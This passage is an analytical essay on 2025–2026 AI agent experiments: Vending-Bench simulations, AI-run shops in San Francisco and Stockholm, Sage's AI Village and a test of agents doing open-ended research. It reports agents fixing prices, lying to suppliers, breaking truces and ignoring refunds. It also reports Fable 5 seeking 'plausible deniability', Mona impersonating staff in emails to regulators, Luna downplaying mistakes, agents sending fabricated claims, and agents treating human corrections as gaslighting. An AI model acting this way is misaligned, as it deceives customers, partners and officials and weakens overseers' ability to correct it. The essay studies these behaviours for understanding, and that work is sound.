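GPT-5.5's result also undermines the idea that an agent has to cheat to win. At least in this game, capability and cheating are less closely linked than Opus 4.6's result alone might suggest.

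That news probably reached fewer people, though the evidence is thin. Sky News, TechRadar, Futurism and BusinessDay all covered Opus 4.6's tactics, and local stations such as Radio Royal republished the Sky story. General news outlets seem to have given GPT-5.5's win much less space. However, Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, shared the news on X. Opus 4.6 had also set a record, which made it bigger news regardless of how it behaved.

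### Opus 4.8 and the question of restraint

A low score can come from restraint as well as inability. If one of two equally skilled shopkeepers pays every fair refund, while the other pays none and gets away with it, the honest one will finish the year with less money. A judge who sees only their bank balances will think the honest shopkeeper is worse at business, when the two actually differ in their willingness to cheat.

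Claude Opus 4.8 looked like an example of this. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), subtitled "Better Alignment, Worse Performance", reported none of the deceptive or power-seeking behaviour that the firm had found in Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and another Anthropic model, Mythos Preview. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, but less often. It did much worse than earlier Opus and Sonnet models on Vending-Bench 2 and lost to GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 in the Arena.

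The details suggest that restraint explains only a small part of the fall, since Opus 4.8 also made mistakes that had nothing to do with scruples. It sent fraudulent suppliers roughly thirty times as much money as Opus 4.7 did, including over $9,000 for a "membership" in one run. It accepted prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated. It often left the machine mostly empty, and in the Arena it refused to lower its Coke price even after customers had stopped buying. Anthropic's system card for the model also points to weak robustness against hostile agents, according to a post on X collected by Backlist.

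Honesty might explain some of the negotiating gap, since lying about a competing offer can bring a price down, but it doesn't explain paying a scammer $9,000.

The setup was also part of the problem. Andon Labs had first run Opus 4.8 at "Max" effort, the setting with the most reasoning before each action. At "High", one step lower, the model did much better, though still worse than Opus 4.7. The firm hypothesizes that longer reasoning filled the model's working memory. The system then had to condense its history more than twice as often, losing information each time. This is a failure of elicitation, because the same model could do better with a different setting.

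GPT-5.5 is a cleaner example of restraint. Doroshenko lists its balance on Vending-Bench 2 as $7,523.84, third among 35 models. It would presumably have finished with more if it had ignored its refund requests, perhaps some hundreds of dollars more, based on Opus 4.6's estimate of what it saved by ignoring them. So restraint can lower a score in this test, but probably not by enough to make a strong agent look incompetent.

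It could matter more in a test where most of the available money comes from cheating. An agent that declined to cheat would score close to zero, and a careless reader would conclude that the agent lacked the skill. Anyone who uses a poor score as reassurance about capability therefore needs to know whether the agent tried and failed or chose not to try.

An agent's reasons for holding back also matter. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 seemed to decline unethical actions because it expected bad consequences. *Learnings from testing Claude Opus 4.8* (Andon Labs, 2026) describes this as "Scared of getting caught". In one case the model rejected a plan to raise prices with a competitor as "risky and probably against the rules". Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, had more often given ethical reasons. If Andon Labs is right about Opus 4.8, the good behaviour could disappear wherever the model expects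 no punishment. However, the evidence is the model's written reasoning, which may not reflect what drives its choices.

Opus 4.8's behaviour also complicates the objection that the models knew they were in a simulation. It was often aware of this, and sometimes used it to justify price-fixing, because no real person would suffer. At other times it wondered what punishments the designers might have programmed in, and behaved better as a result. Simulation awareness can therefore make a model look either worse or better than it would be in a real shop, so a sceptic who dismisses the cartels for this reason should be equally cautious about the clean runs.

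### Fable 5 cheats and loses

Two weeks later, some of the tactics that Opus 4.8 had largely dropped reappeared in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model lied to a supplier about a cheaper competing offer and planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock so that it could dictate the competitor's prices.

Fable 5 competed against GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 in five Arena runs and was the only model to propose price-fixing. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but this time GPT-5.5 never did. In a separate set of business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. The difference is suggestive but not conclusive, because if the two models were equally inclined to form cartels, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about one time in ten.

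Fable 5 also sent other agents about six times as many emails as Opus 4.8 did, so it had more opportunities to collude. But Andon Labs found that the share of emails about coordination was also more than twice as high for Fable 5 as for Opus 4.8.

Andon Labs was most struck by Fable 5's reasoning. The model first ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". This makes it hard to argue that the model did not understand the rules. Yet it refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. The firm speculated that the model's limits depended on how easy an act was to detect rather than how much harm it would do.

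None of this helped Fable 5 win. It finished behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 in the Arena and scored below Opus 4.7 on Vending-Bench 2 at every effort setting. Its testers had reason to worry about its propensities even though it did rather badly at the job. Someone who saw only its score might have grouped it with the harmless failures of 2025.

### Opus 5 and the broken agreements

The most recent of these results is from July 2026, when Claude Opus 5 set a record on Vending-Bench 2 with an average balance of $11,181.87. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that the model invented bids from suppliers, broke truces and ignored refunds. The article adds that a simulation does not prove the model would act this way in a real business.

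In the Arena, Opus 5 faced OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Reece (2026), quoting TechCrunch, describes how Sol started a cartel. All three agents were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. Once the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14.

Opus 5 was not dependable either, since it broke truces. Those broken truces are better evidence that other businesses could not rely on its word than that it caused harm, because when a member of a price-fixing cartel breaks the agreement by charging less, its customers benefit.

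According to TechFeed, Opus 5 earned its record $11,182 in the test without competitors, although Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) presents the figure as a result of this competition. In the Arena, Opus 5 came second with about $7,000, behind Sol with about $7,400 and ahead of Kimi K3 with about $3,200. Opus 5 did collude with its rivals, but it did not win that round, despite the headline of the RuntimeWire article that TechFeed was summarising, which said it had colluded "to win" the simulation.

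The same article contrasted the result with Anthropic's claim, a few days earlier, that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deception among its recent models. One competition cannot refute a claim about an average over many situations, but it does show that a model with a low average rate of deception can still deceive when competing for money. Businesses would presumably want to use agents in that kind of setting.

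Reece ended his post with the advice "Don't make your AI the CEO quite yet." The line resembles the jokes about Claudius and the tungsten cubes, but those were about an agent that could not make money. Sol undercut its partners by a cent and finished first, so the reason not to promote it is that nobody could trust it.

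## An AI-run shop and café in 2026

In April 2026, two months after Opus 4.6 organised a cartel in a simulation, Andon Labs put AI agents in charge of two real businesses. Luna runs Andon Market, a boutique in San Francisco, and Mona runs a café in Stockholm. Neither business has made a profit, and journalists have made plenty of new jokes about the agents' mistakes. But between them the agents hired staff, found contractors and obtained permits, which made this a much broader test than Claudius's office fridge.

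### Opening the shop

Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on the shop at $7,500 a month. It gave Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to make a profit. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Luna watches the shop through security cameras and instructs the staff on Slack.

Luna handled much of the opening well. It designed the brand, chose the stock and commissioned a mural. It found painters on Yelp, instructed them by phone, paid them and left a review, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) adds that Luna advertised jobs and held about 20 interviews by video call, with its camera off. It turned down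 computer science and physics students because they had never worked in a shop. It also arranged rubbish collection and a security system.

People still did a good deal behind the scenes. Andon Labs formally employs the staff, guarantees their pay and, according to Moneywise, approves significant purchases. A monitoring system compares what Luna does with its instructions and alerts the company if Luna breaks them.

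The mistakes began within weeks. Luna bought too many scented candles, which Bloomberg reported in *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). It also failed to schedule any staff for three days. Backlund told ABC7 New York, in *This San Francisco store is run by artificial intelligence*, that Luna then wrote a series of messages downplaying the mistake. The headline of SFist's *AI Store Manager Paying Female Employees Less, Can't Stop Ordering Candles* (2026) lists possible pay discrimination alongside the surplus of candles, as if they were faults of the same kind.

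It isn't always clear which of the shop's oddities were Luna's idea. At first the goods had no price tags, and customers had to pick up a phone and ask Luna what things cost. Schäfer writes in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* that Luna wanted this and that the staff overruled Luna so the shop could function. But according to the trade body Shop! Association, the founders told the New York Times that they had left the tags off themselves to make customers talk to Luna. If the founders' version is right, the missing price tags that people laugh at were a human decision.

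### The forgotten attendance policy

In August 2026 Andon Labs announced that Luna had dismissed a worker for the first time. Luna had been slow to act against the worker, who had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. It had written an attendance policy but lost track of it, so for months it only issued warnings and arranged extra training. Luna recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs asked it to look for its own rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. People at the company then reviewed the decision and carried it out.

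In *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, it seemed to Barmann (2026) that the humans had led Luna to its decision to fire. He also describes a worker testing the limits. Luna approved a trip to buy snacks with the company card and then withdrew its approval, but the worker bought them anyway. After the dismissal, Luna too hastily recommended a replacement who had missed their first interview.

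Losing the policy was a failure of long-horizon coherence, much like when Claudius abolished its discount codes and then offered them again. A newer model did not clearly solve the problem. According to News Anyway, Luna was running on Claude Fable 5 by July, when an employee who had said they would be half an hour late opened the shop 91 minutes late and Luna recorded "no issue".

etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) counts 27 late arrivals that led to no warning at all. That is hard to square with the months of warnings that Stan describes, unless the two accounts cover different employees or periods.

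Luna's failure to remember its own rules about lateness made it a lenient boss, but the same failing can also put workers at risk when the rules are there to protect them. etailment, citing the German magazine Spiegel, reports that Andon Labs had to step in several times because Luna did not reliably follow employment law unless the staff watched out for it themselves.

Lukas Petersson is pleased that Luna treats the staff kindly, but he says more ruthless models made more money in the company's tests. GPT-5.5 was an exception, because it paid its refunds and still beat Opus 4.7, so Luna's kindness may not be why the shop loses money.

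### Where the shop's money went

By September 2026 Luna had a little under $62,000 of its $100,000 left. Schäfer, who also relies on Spiegel, puts sales at about $25,000 from 800 items and the cost of running the AI at about $26,000. etailment gives roughly $20,000 for each. On either set of figures, running the AI cost about as much as the shop's total sales, before counting stock, staff or rent.

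The rent was a serious problem too. Sales of $25,000 come to between $160 and $205 a day, depending on whether the figures cover five months or four, while the lease costs about $250 a day. Those sales could not have covered the rent even if all the stock had been free. In April, Luna had estimated that the shop needed to take in about $500 a day to break even.

The real loss was probably larger than $38,000. If the shop used up $38,000 of its budget and its $25,000 of sales, it spent about $63,000. Four months of rent and the AI bill come to $56,000, which would leave $7,000 for the stock, the painters and the wages of at least two people. That is far too little, so Andon Labs must have paid some of these costs separately.

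Luna was partly to blame for the weak sales. It charged $28 for a mug and $48 for a history of the atomic bomb, although the label under Luna's own showed a price of $25 for the book. It also failed to get a permit for the shop's awning and sign, which an employee thought a human would have done long before. One of its better ideas was to let local artists and traders sell tea, ceramics and children's books in the shop, on terms it negotiated with them.

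Luna predicted a profit within three months of opening, but the founders of Andon Labs told KTVU, in *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, that this was unlikely. They planned to keep replacing the model with better ones and thought the shop could make a profit at some point during its three-year lease. The people who knew the system best had therefore expected a loss in the first five months.

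### The café in Stockholm

Mona, which ran on Google's Gemini, opened its café in mid-April on a budget of just over $21,000. Republic World's *Human Barista, AI Boss?* describes how Mona arranged electricity and internet contracts, got permits for food handling and outdoor seating, and opened accounts with wholesalers. Mona also advertised for baristas on LinkedIn and Indeed, interviewed them by phone and hired two.

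One of them, Kajetan Grzelczak, told reporters that Mona was a surprisingly good boss. Dagens PS, in *Stockholms-fiket som drivs av AI-Mona*, quotes him as saying that he was free to express his opinions and add his own items to the menu, and that it was much nicer than other cafés where he had worked. But he also filled a "wall of shame" with Mona's needless purchases, including ten litres of oil and nine litres of tinned coconut milk.

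The best of these stories come from Andon Labs itself. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's account of how Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and the staff explained that the eggs would probably explode. Mona then tried to solve the problem of fresh tomatoes spoiling by ordering 22.5 kg of tinned ones for fresh sandwiches.

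Mona also bought 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the limit on how much text the model can take in at once. When an old order no longer fitted within that limit, Mona couldn't take it into account when placing new ones. That could explain the repeat purchases, but not why Mona ordered eggs when the kitchen had no way to cook them.

### One café, two headlines

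Two outlets reached opposite conclusions about the café's first weeks. On 12 May 2026, Futurism presented Mona as driving the café out of business and wrote that the experiment was going "about as well as you'd expect". On 15 May, PYMNTS published *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026).

Futurism reported that Mona had sold $5,700 worth of food and drink and spent over $16,000 of the café's budget. The article fairly credited Mona with the permits, the contracts and the hiring, but said that Mona had spent more than three quarters of the budget "by buying needless supplies".

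This claim about the cause is almost certainly wrong. Republic World, which appears to have carried the agency story that Futurism drew on, says much of the cash went on one-time setup costs. Futurism mentioned those costs too, but only as an explanation the café's operators were hoping for. Gloves, napkins and tinned tomatoes are cheap, so it would take an extraordinary quantity of them to use up $16,000. PYMNTS reports that Mona had to meet a deadline for a $13,000 deposit. It is unclear whether the deposit came out of the budget, but if it did, it accounts for most of the missing money, and deposits are usually refundable.

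PYMNTS based its headline on the café's revenue of 44,000 Swedish kronor, or about $4,659, in its first 14 days. "Boomed" is a strange word for this, because a newly opened café has no earlier sales to compare with, and revenue alone doesn't show whether a business is doing well. More than a quarter of the money seems to have come from two unusual deals. One customer paid $952 for 300 coffees to give away, and a start-up paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. Mona deserves credit for negotiating both deals, but neither was a sign of steady trade.

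Business appears to have been slowing. The total in Futurism is only about $1,000 higher than the one in PYMNTS, though it covers a longer period. The comparison is rough because the exact dates of the two counts are uncertain.

The two articles were much more alike than their headlines. Each outlet had evidence of both competence and incompetence but chose a headline that fitted only one of them. PYMNTS mentioned the eggs in its opening paragraph. It also reported that Mona missed its main wholesaler's deadline five times, which led to expensive emergency orders. One of these arrived at 5 a.m. and brought a barista in on his day off. Mona also placed ten separate orders with another supplier in 48 hours, wasting $106 on delivery.

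Futurism also got the history wrong. It wrote that the agent in Anthropic's office had refused refunds, lied, and wasted money on tungsten cubes. The refused refunds happened in the later Vending-Bench simulations, which Republic World correctly describes as a simulation. The Futurism article combined the behavior of a clumsy agent from 2025 with that of a much more capable and dishonest one from 2026, and presented it as a single disaster.

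The OECD's *AI-Managed Café in Stockholm Raises Labor and Ethical Concerns* (2026), another AI-generated entry in its incident database, appeared before either of these accounts and treats the café as a problem for workers' rights. It states that no direct harm has occurred, but then says that the system directly led to violations of labour rights.

### An empty counter in November

Six months later the café was doing much worse. When it opened, it served avocado toast and lattes and looked like any other café, according to Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*, and it took in about $330 a day in its first two weeks. In November, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) found that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days. On many of those days, running Mona cost at least as much as it took in.

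By then, Andon Labs had moved Mona to a newer OpenAI model. Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"*, a Vietnamese account of the November findings, describes a food counter with only plastic-wrapped chocolate balls on it. Pastries had been going to waste during the summer, so Mona had stopped ordering any fresh food. Office workers and families came in at lunchtime, found nothing to eat and left, some vowing never to return.

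Kenh14's article opens by blaming this decision on the new model, but it also dates the decision to the summer and says that Andon Labs upgraded the model to prepare for the winter. If those dates are right, the older model probably stopped the orders. The evidence shows only that the newer model had not restarted them by November.

The empty counter is a more interesting failure than the rubber gloves. A bigger memory might have stopped Mona from ordering gloves twice, but Mona had not forgotten about the pastries. It had identified a real problem and solved it in a way that defeated the purpose of having a café. A human manager asked to cut waste would normally understand without being told that the café still had to sell food.

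### What the losses measure

The losses depend on the equipment around the model, the rent and the difficulty of the trade as well as on the AI, though people often treat them as a score for the AI. Luna's losses also seem to cover two models, Sonnet 4.6 and Fable 5, and Mona's cover a Google model and an OpenAI one. When Luna opened its shop, Opus 4.6 held the record on Andon Labs' own test, ahead of Sonnet 4.6. The losses are therefore a poor estimate of what the best model of late 2026 could do.

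Better scaffolding would probably have prevented some of the failures. Mona would have been much less likely to buy thousands of gloves if its ordering tool had displayed everything already in the storeroom. Claudius improved once it could always see what it had paid for each item, and Luna used the attendance policy sensibly enough once someone had reminded it that the policy existed. But the eggs and the empty counter seem to be failures of judgement, which a stock list would not have fixed.

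Many people who open shops and cafés also lose money in their first year. Failure rates for new businesses aren't much help in comparing them with Andon Market, because those rates count businesses that close, and Andon Market can stay open for as long as Andon Labs is willing to pay for it, however much it loses. A fair test would give a human manager the same budget and a shop on the same street at the same rent. Without such a test, nobody can say how much of the $38,000 a competent person would also have lost.

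Publicity further complicates the comparison. Many of the café's early customers came because the idea of an AI manager amused them. SFist notes that the only customers a New York Times reporter described meeting at Andon Market were two Australian tourists who had used AI to plan their holiday. A normal boutique doesn't attract customers through this kind of novelty, so it doesn't risk losing them when the novelty wears off. Barmann suggests that the shop has no clear purpose except to market Andon Labs. If he is right, the newspaper coverage around the world may be worth the shop's $38,000 loss to its owner.

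Luna's AI bill was $26,000 for four or five months, or between $62,000 and $78,000 a year, which is plausibly what a small shop would pay a human manager. Grzelczak, the barista, thought workers like him were safe and middle managers should worry. At these prices an owner would save little by replacing a manager with Luna, though that could change quickly if models became cheaper.

### Deceiving people outside a simulation

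PYMNTS reports that Mona impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators, and mentions this in the same sentence as the 120 eggs. The impersonation was the most worrying thing either agent did, though it cost almost nothing. Unlike Opus 4.6, which cheated a simulated customer, Mona was writing to real officials on behalf of a real business.

Mona may not have intended to deceive anyone. It might have signed the emails with its staff's names because it had learned that official letters come from people, or because it thought an official would be more likely to answer a human. But the officials would have been misled whatever the reason. Luna's behaviour raises a similar question on a smaller scale, since it didn't always tell job applicants it was an AI and it played down the three days without staff.

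These incidents are minor, but they are evidence about propensity, which a balance sheet can't provide. They are no sign that either agent was trying to escape human control. The two businesses also show how much access people will already give an agent they know is unreliable. Andon Labs let Luna use a bank account, security cameras and a company card, and choose whom to hire. The company did this as a controlled experiment, with staff watching for mistakes. A business that only wanted to save money might give an agent the same access without anyone checking on it.

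## Agents that stall on open-ended goals

Luna and Mona could check a bank balance to see how they were doing. Agents in the AI Village, an experiment that the nonprofit Sage began in April 2025, get goals such as reducing global poverty, where progress is much harder to measure. Some have spent days documenting computer faults that did not exist. In 2026 the Village's agents raised about a quarter as much for charity as weaker agents had the year before.

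### How the Village works

In the AI Village, each agent gets its own computer, internet access, a Google account and a group chat with the other agents. The Village began with four agents running for two hours each weekday. *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, Tekofsky's report for Sage, covers the first nine months, when 19 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google worked on 16 goals. By the time Kozobarich described the Village as an outside observer in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, 27 agents were running for eight hours a day.

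The agents' memory system explains some of their stranger behaviour. After 40 actions, an agent writes down what it wants to keep, and when its notes get too long it condenses them. Kozobarich points out that this process tends to keep the conclusions but lose the doubts and the reasoning. If an agent misses a button and notes that the button is broken, it may start its next session treating that as fact.

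### Imaginary faults

In the summer of 2025, the agents competed to sell their own merchandise online. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, spent most of two weeks unable to list a product because it kept clicking in the wrong place. On 9 July it published "A Desperate Message from a Trapped AI: My Plea for Help". *Why we need a machine sociology #5* (Carrigan, 2026) quotes the message, in which the agent wrote that "catastrophic system failures" had trapped it and that it did not lack strategy or effort. Sage's staff fixed its computer and talked it through the problem.

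*I'm Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected* is the agent's own account of the competition, with a note from a human editor. The editor attributes most of the "bugs" to the agent's mistakes but adds that the scaffolding for its terminal, the window for typing commands, did have a fault at one point.

That December, Sage let each agent choose its own goal for a week. *Each agent* (2025), published by AI Digest, the Sage website that hosts the Village, describes how Gemini 2.5 Pro and the newer Gemini 3 Pro began by classifying supposed system bugs. Their "Atlas of Friction" had entries such as "The Toast Blockade" and "Search Bar Resistance". A staff member then told the agents that in the vast majority of cases they had made the wrong input. Gemini 3 Pro responded with a guide to reality that included the law "The environment is stable. We are clumsy."

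In the same week, Gemini 2.5 Pro took two and a half days to receive one file. It tried email, shared links and several command-line tools before another agent sent the file through the chat in 24 pieces. This account comes from AI Digest's summary, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote and which carries a warning about possible inaccuracies. The summary is inconsistent about Gemini's role, since it also quotes a timeline in which Gemini fails to send the file.

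Other agents did useful work that week. DeepSeek-V3.2 built a dashboard of the Village's activity, and several agents cleared their inboxes. A reader who heard only about the file would have missed most of what the group did.

By June 2026 Gemini 2.5 Pro had moved on to a "Hostile Environment Manifesto", in which it claimed "irrefutable proof" that an intelligent adversary was working against it through the computer. AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026) says this episode lasted weeks. Sage asked the other agents to help, and they talked Gemini out of the belief in nine minutes, according to AI Village's *Saving Gemini*. The correction was still in its memory a week later, but Gemini kept misclicking and now blamed bugs instead of an adversary.

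During those nine minutes, Gemini decided to dismantle its computer's firewall to deal with the adversary, and other agents urged it to stop. An agent that misunderstands its situation this badly is unlikely to carry out a clever plan, but it can still do damage if it controls security settings. This is an accident risk, which incompetence makes worse.

False beliefs also spread between agents. Gemini's complaints led others to doubt their own computers. When the agents were organising an event, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people, and the others agreed that it existed, which wasted more than eight hours. Kozobarich describes how the agents also spent a day looking for an imaginary document. When people told them it did not exist, the agents took the correction as gaslighting. One later wrote that they had chosen to trust their "collective experience over official pronouncements".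 This is funny in a chat experiment, but human oversight depends on agents accepting such corrections.

### The rest of the 2025 record

The agents also finished a good deal of what Sage asked them to do:

| Result in 2025 | Part that people played |
|---|---|
| About $2,000 raised for charity | People could join the agents' chat |
| An event in a San Francisco park with 23 people | People could join the chat |
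| $200 of merchandise sold | Sage closed the chat to people partway through |
| 39 participants recruited for a study | Chat closed |
| 98 subscribers to one agent's newsletter in a week | Chat closed |

Claude Sonnet 3.7 raised most of the charity money. It also ran Anthropic's first shop at a loss that same spring, so one model could look competent or hopeless depending on the job.

Tekofsky calls the later results almost fully autonomous, though the Village's viewers often served as the agents' audience and customers. Without those viewers, the newsletter would have had a harder time finding 98 readers. The study was weak as research because the agents accidentally left out a control condition. Sage had to stop them from unintentionally misleading participants about payment and ethics board approval.

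Tekofsky found that agents from late 2025 did much better than those from early in the year. OpenAI's o3 regularly abandoned its goals to work on spreadsheets and invented resources such as a phone and a budget, while GPT-5.2 did neither. In a chess tournament, Claude Opus 4.5 played 15 matches and Sonnet 3.7 played 8. When the agents built a digital museum, Opus made 18 exhibits and Sonnet made 8.

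These comparisons are informal, because the Village has only one copy of each model and each copy carries accumulated memories. A fresh Gemini 2.5 Pro might never have decided that its computer was broken. The improvement was also uneven. Tekofsky cites Gemini 3 Pro as a model that keeps going after setbacks without distress, yet it helped write the Atlas of Friction. Still, the change is large and covers models from three companies, so it is hard to treat the stalls of early 2025 as a lasting limit.

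Some of the more effective agents caused other problems. While promoting a benefits eligibility checker and an online game, Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails, most of which contained invented claims. Only dozens reached anyone, because the agents had made up many of the addresses. The charity Heifer International sent a polite rejection. Kozobarich reports that the agents treated it as an endorsement and eventually told other organisations that Heifer's teams were using the benefits tool to check over 100 million people.

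Sage then reviewed 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning and found 64 cases, roughly one in 1,700, in which an agent stated an intention to fabricate something and did it. The figure probably understates how often the agents misled people, because many false claims came with no stated intention to deceive. The Claude agents were capable enough to mislead strangers, whereas Gemini's misclicks mostly slowed its own work.

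### Less money from better agents

Sage repeated the charity goal in 2026 with newer models. Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, gives the result:

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Money raised | About $2,000 | $510 |
| People in the agents' chat | Yes | No |
| Twitter following | Hundreds (Sonnet 3.7) | Barely 10 (GPT-5.4) |
| Where the support or promotion was focused | Most donations came from people watching the agents | Most promotion went to other AI agents |

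Tekofsky's main explanation is that fewer people were excited enough to follow along. With the chat closed, people could no longer joke with the agents or help them. People had also become familiar with agents through their jobs, so an AI-run fundraiser was less novel. Meanwhile, the agents' work had improved. They made several websites, a promotional video and a quiz.

The total depends on how many people see the appeal, what share of them give and how much each person gives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 people follow the first fundraiser, one in ten donates and the average gift is $100, for a total of $2,000. If only 25 people follow the second and the average gift is the same, agents who persuade twice as large a share of them will raise $500, a quarter as much.

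Sage had also changed the rules after the misleading emails of 2025, telling the agents not to send unsolicited messages to people. Kozobarich confirms that the agents in a fundraiser for Doctors Without Borders could not contact strangers and were hesitant to create social media accounts. Part of the shortfall may therefore be due to restraint.

The agents made some poor decisions of their own. They worried that donors would not trust an AI-run campaign and put more effort into ways to verify it than into finding donors. They also promoted it mainly to other agents, who were unlikely to give. On one blogging platform for agents, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments. An experienced human fundraiser would probably have noticed that no potential donors were reading.

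The $510 is some evidence about judgement, but the drop from $2,000 is almost useless for measuring how capability changed. To measure that, Sage would have to run old and new agents at the same time, with similar audiences and the same rules, and repeat the comparison several times. Tekofsky draws the same conclusion, answering "Obviously not!" to the question of whether the 2025 models were better at fundraising.

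A second repeat had a similar result. In June 2026 Sage asked four agents to organise another event in San Francisco, with a $1,000 budget and a week of help from Larissa Schiavo, an experienced event organiser. AI Digest's *Organise an event!* (2026) reports that over 70 people signed up and 15 came, compared with 23 at the 2025 event. One guest held a coat hanger up to the camera, and three agents confidently identified it as a utility knife, a piece of cloth or strap, and a blank white rectangle.

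Attendance is again weak evidence about the agents' abilities. The drop from 23 guests to 15 is a small difference between two single evenings, and a party organised by AI was no longer new. The agents had checked the venue's address, built working web pages for the guests and prepared printed materials. They did struggle to respond in time during the live event, and one missed its turn to speak twice.

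### Two research papers in six days

A fundraiser's results depend on what the public does. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, including Tekofsky (2026), designed a stricter test in which experts judged the work itself. Whether agents can do this research matters for AI risk because forecasts of explosive AI progress often assume that agents will take over AI research.

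Kirgis and colleagues took the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent tried to answer each question without seeing the paper, and the paper's authors graded the result as if reviewing it for the conference. Because the findings were not online, the agent could not look them up.

This avoids problems with the two usual methods. Most tests of AI research give the agent a score to improve, so they don't test whether it can decide what to investigate. Some developers have instead sent AI-written papers to conferences whose reviewers don't know who wrote them. But a developer can submit many papers and announce only the successes, which biases the evidence in AI's favour.

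One question was whether a language model's personality can be broken down into traits that developers control by adjusting the model's weights. The other was how to build an alarm that goes off when a model for analysing tables of data becomes less accurate on new data. Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold that works with models from different companies. Each had six days, including a one-day extension, along with $3,000 to run the model and separate credits for experiments.

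The agents handled the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The team had to fix one fault in OpenClaw and asked for a more readable rewrite at the end. Before the test, nine of eleven collaborators expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve, so even people who study agents underestimated them on this point. The original authors noticed that the agents' first ideas resembled their own early approaches.

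Even so, the original authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personality paper scored 2 and the alarm paper scored 1. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original alarm paper, objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they did not work, and concluded that no such signal could work. David Africa, who reviewed the personality paper, called its experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand". Both papers also exceeded the nine-page limit, which would have disqualified them before review.

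The logs show that the personality agent had set aside 42 hours for exploring ideas but settled on a method after five. Both agents dropped their most ambitious ideas early, after weak tests on small or artificial data. An AI reviewer built into the scaffold never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds of revision and raised many of the complaints that the human experts later made. The agents needed a new approach but responded by adding caveats to their claims. They finished with more than half of their model budgets unspent.

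These agents gave up claims when the evidence went against them, unlike Gemini with its imaginary adversary. Kirgis and colleagues found no evidence that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to make a paper look better. That is a good sign about how they tend to behave in this setting.

### How much two papers can show

Two failures in two attempts rule out little on their own, because an agent that succeeded at half of all such projects would fail both about a quarter of the time. The marks and logs are more informative than the count. They show that neither paper came close to acceptance and that both agents went wrong in similar ways.

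A further run makes it less likely that OpenClaw was the cause. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. This agent found a more realistic dataset but again made no new contribution and ran experiments that were too small. It also mismanaged its budget in the opposite way, spending the $3,000 in just over two days and leaving nearly 100 hours unused.

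Several limitations still call for caution. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own solutions. No human researcher attempted the same questions in six days, and the original authors had taken months. Kirgis and colleagues spent less time refining the Codex scaffold than the OpenClaw one. They could not test Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, because Anthropic had limited its abilities in AI research. Some of the team are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence, and they disclose this as a possible bias.

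The results also don't extend to long projects in general. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper from the same group, describes an agent that built and published an iPhone app almost unaided, running on an older model, Opus 4.6. An app has a fairly clear finishing point, while a researcher has to judge whether an answer is any good and when to abandon it. The rejected papers are reasonable evidence of a weakness in that kind of judgement in mid-2026, but they can't show how common it is across AI research or how long it will last.

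### Reassurance about the pace of progress

Few writers seem to have used the Village's stalls to argue that AI is safe. Carrigan retold Gemini's plea as a warning that the internet would soon be full of "lost and confused LLMs". Kozobarich thought failures that look funny now could become a hidden problem as agents take on real work that affects people's money, health and homes. Tekofsky used the 2025 record to argue that agents were improving fast.

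The research test did produce some narrowly reassuring headlines. Nature's *AI isn’t ready to research itself* (2026) and Buntz's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* (2026) are about what AI can do now. A third, *AI’s recursive self-improvement might not come so quickly after all* (2026), is also reassuring about how soon AI will improve itself. None of these headlines is a claim that jobs are safe or that AI cannot cause a catastrophe.

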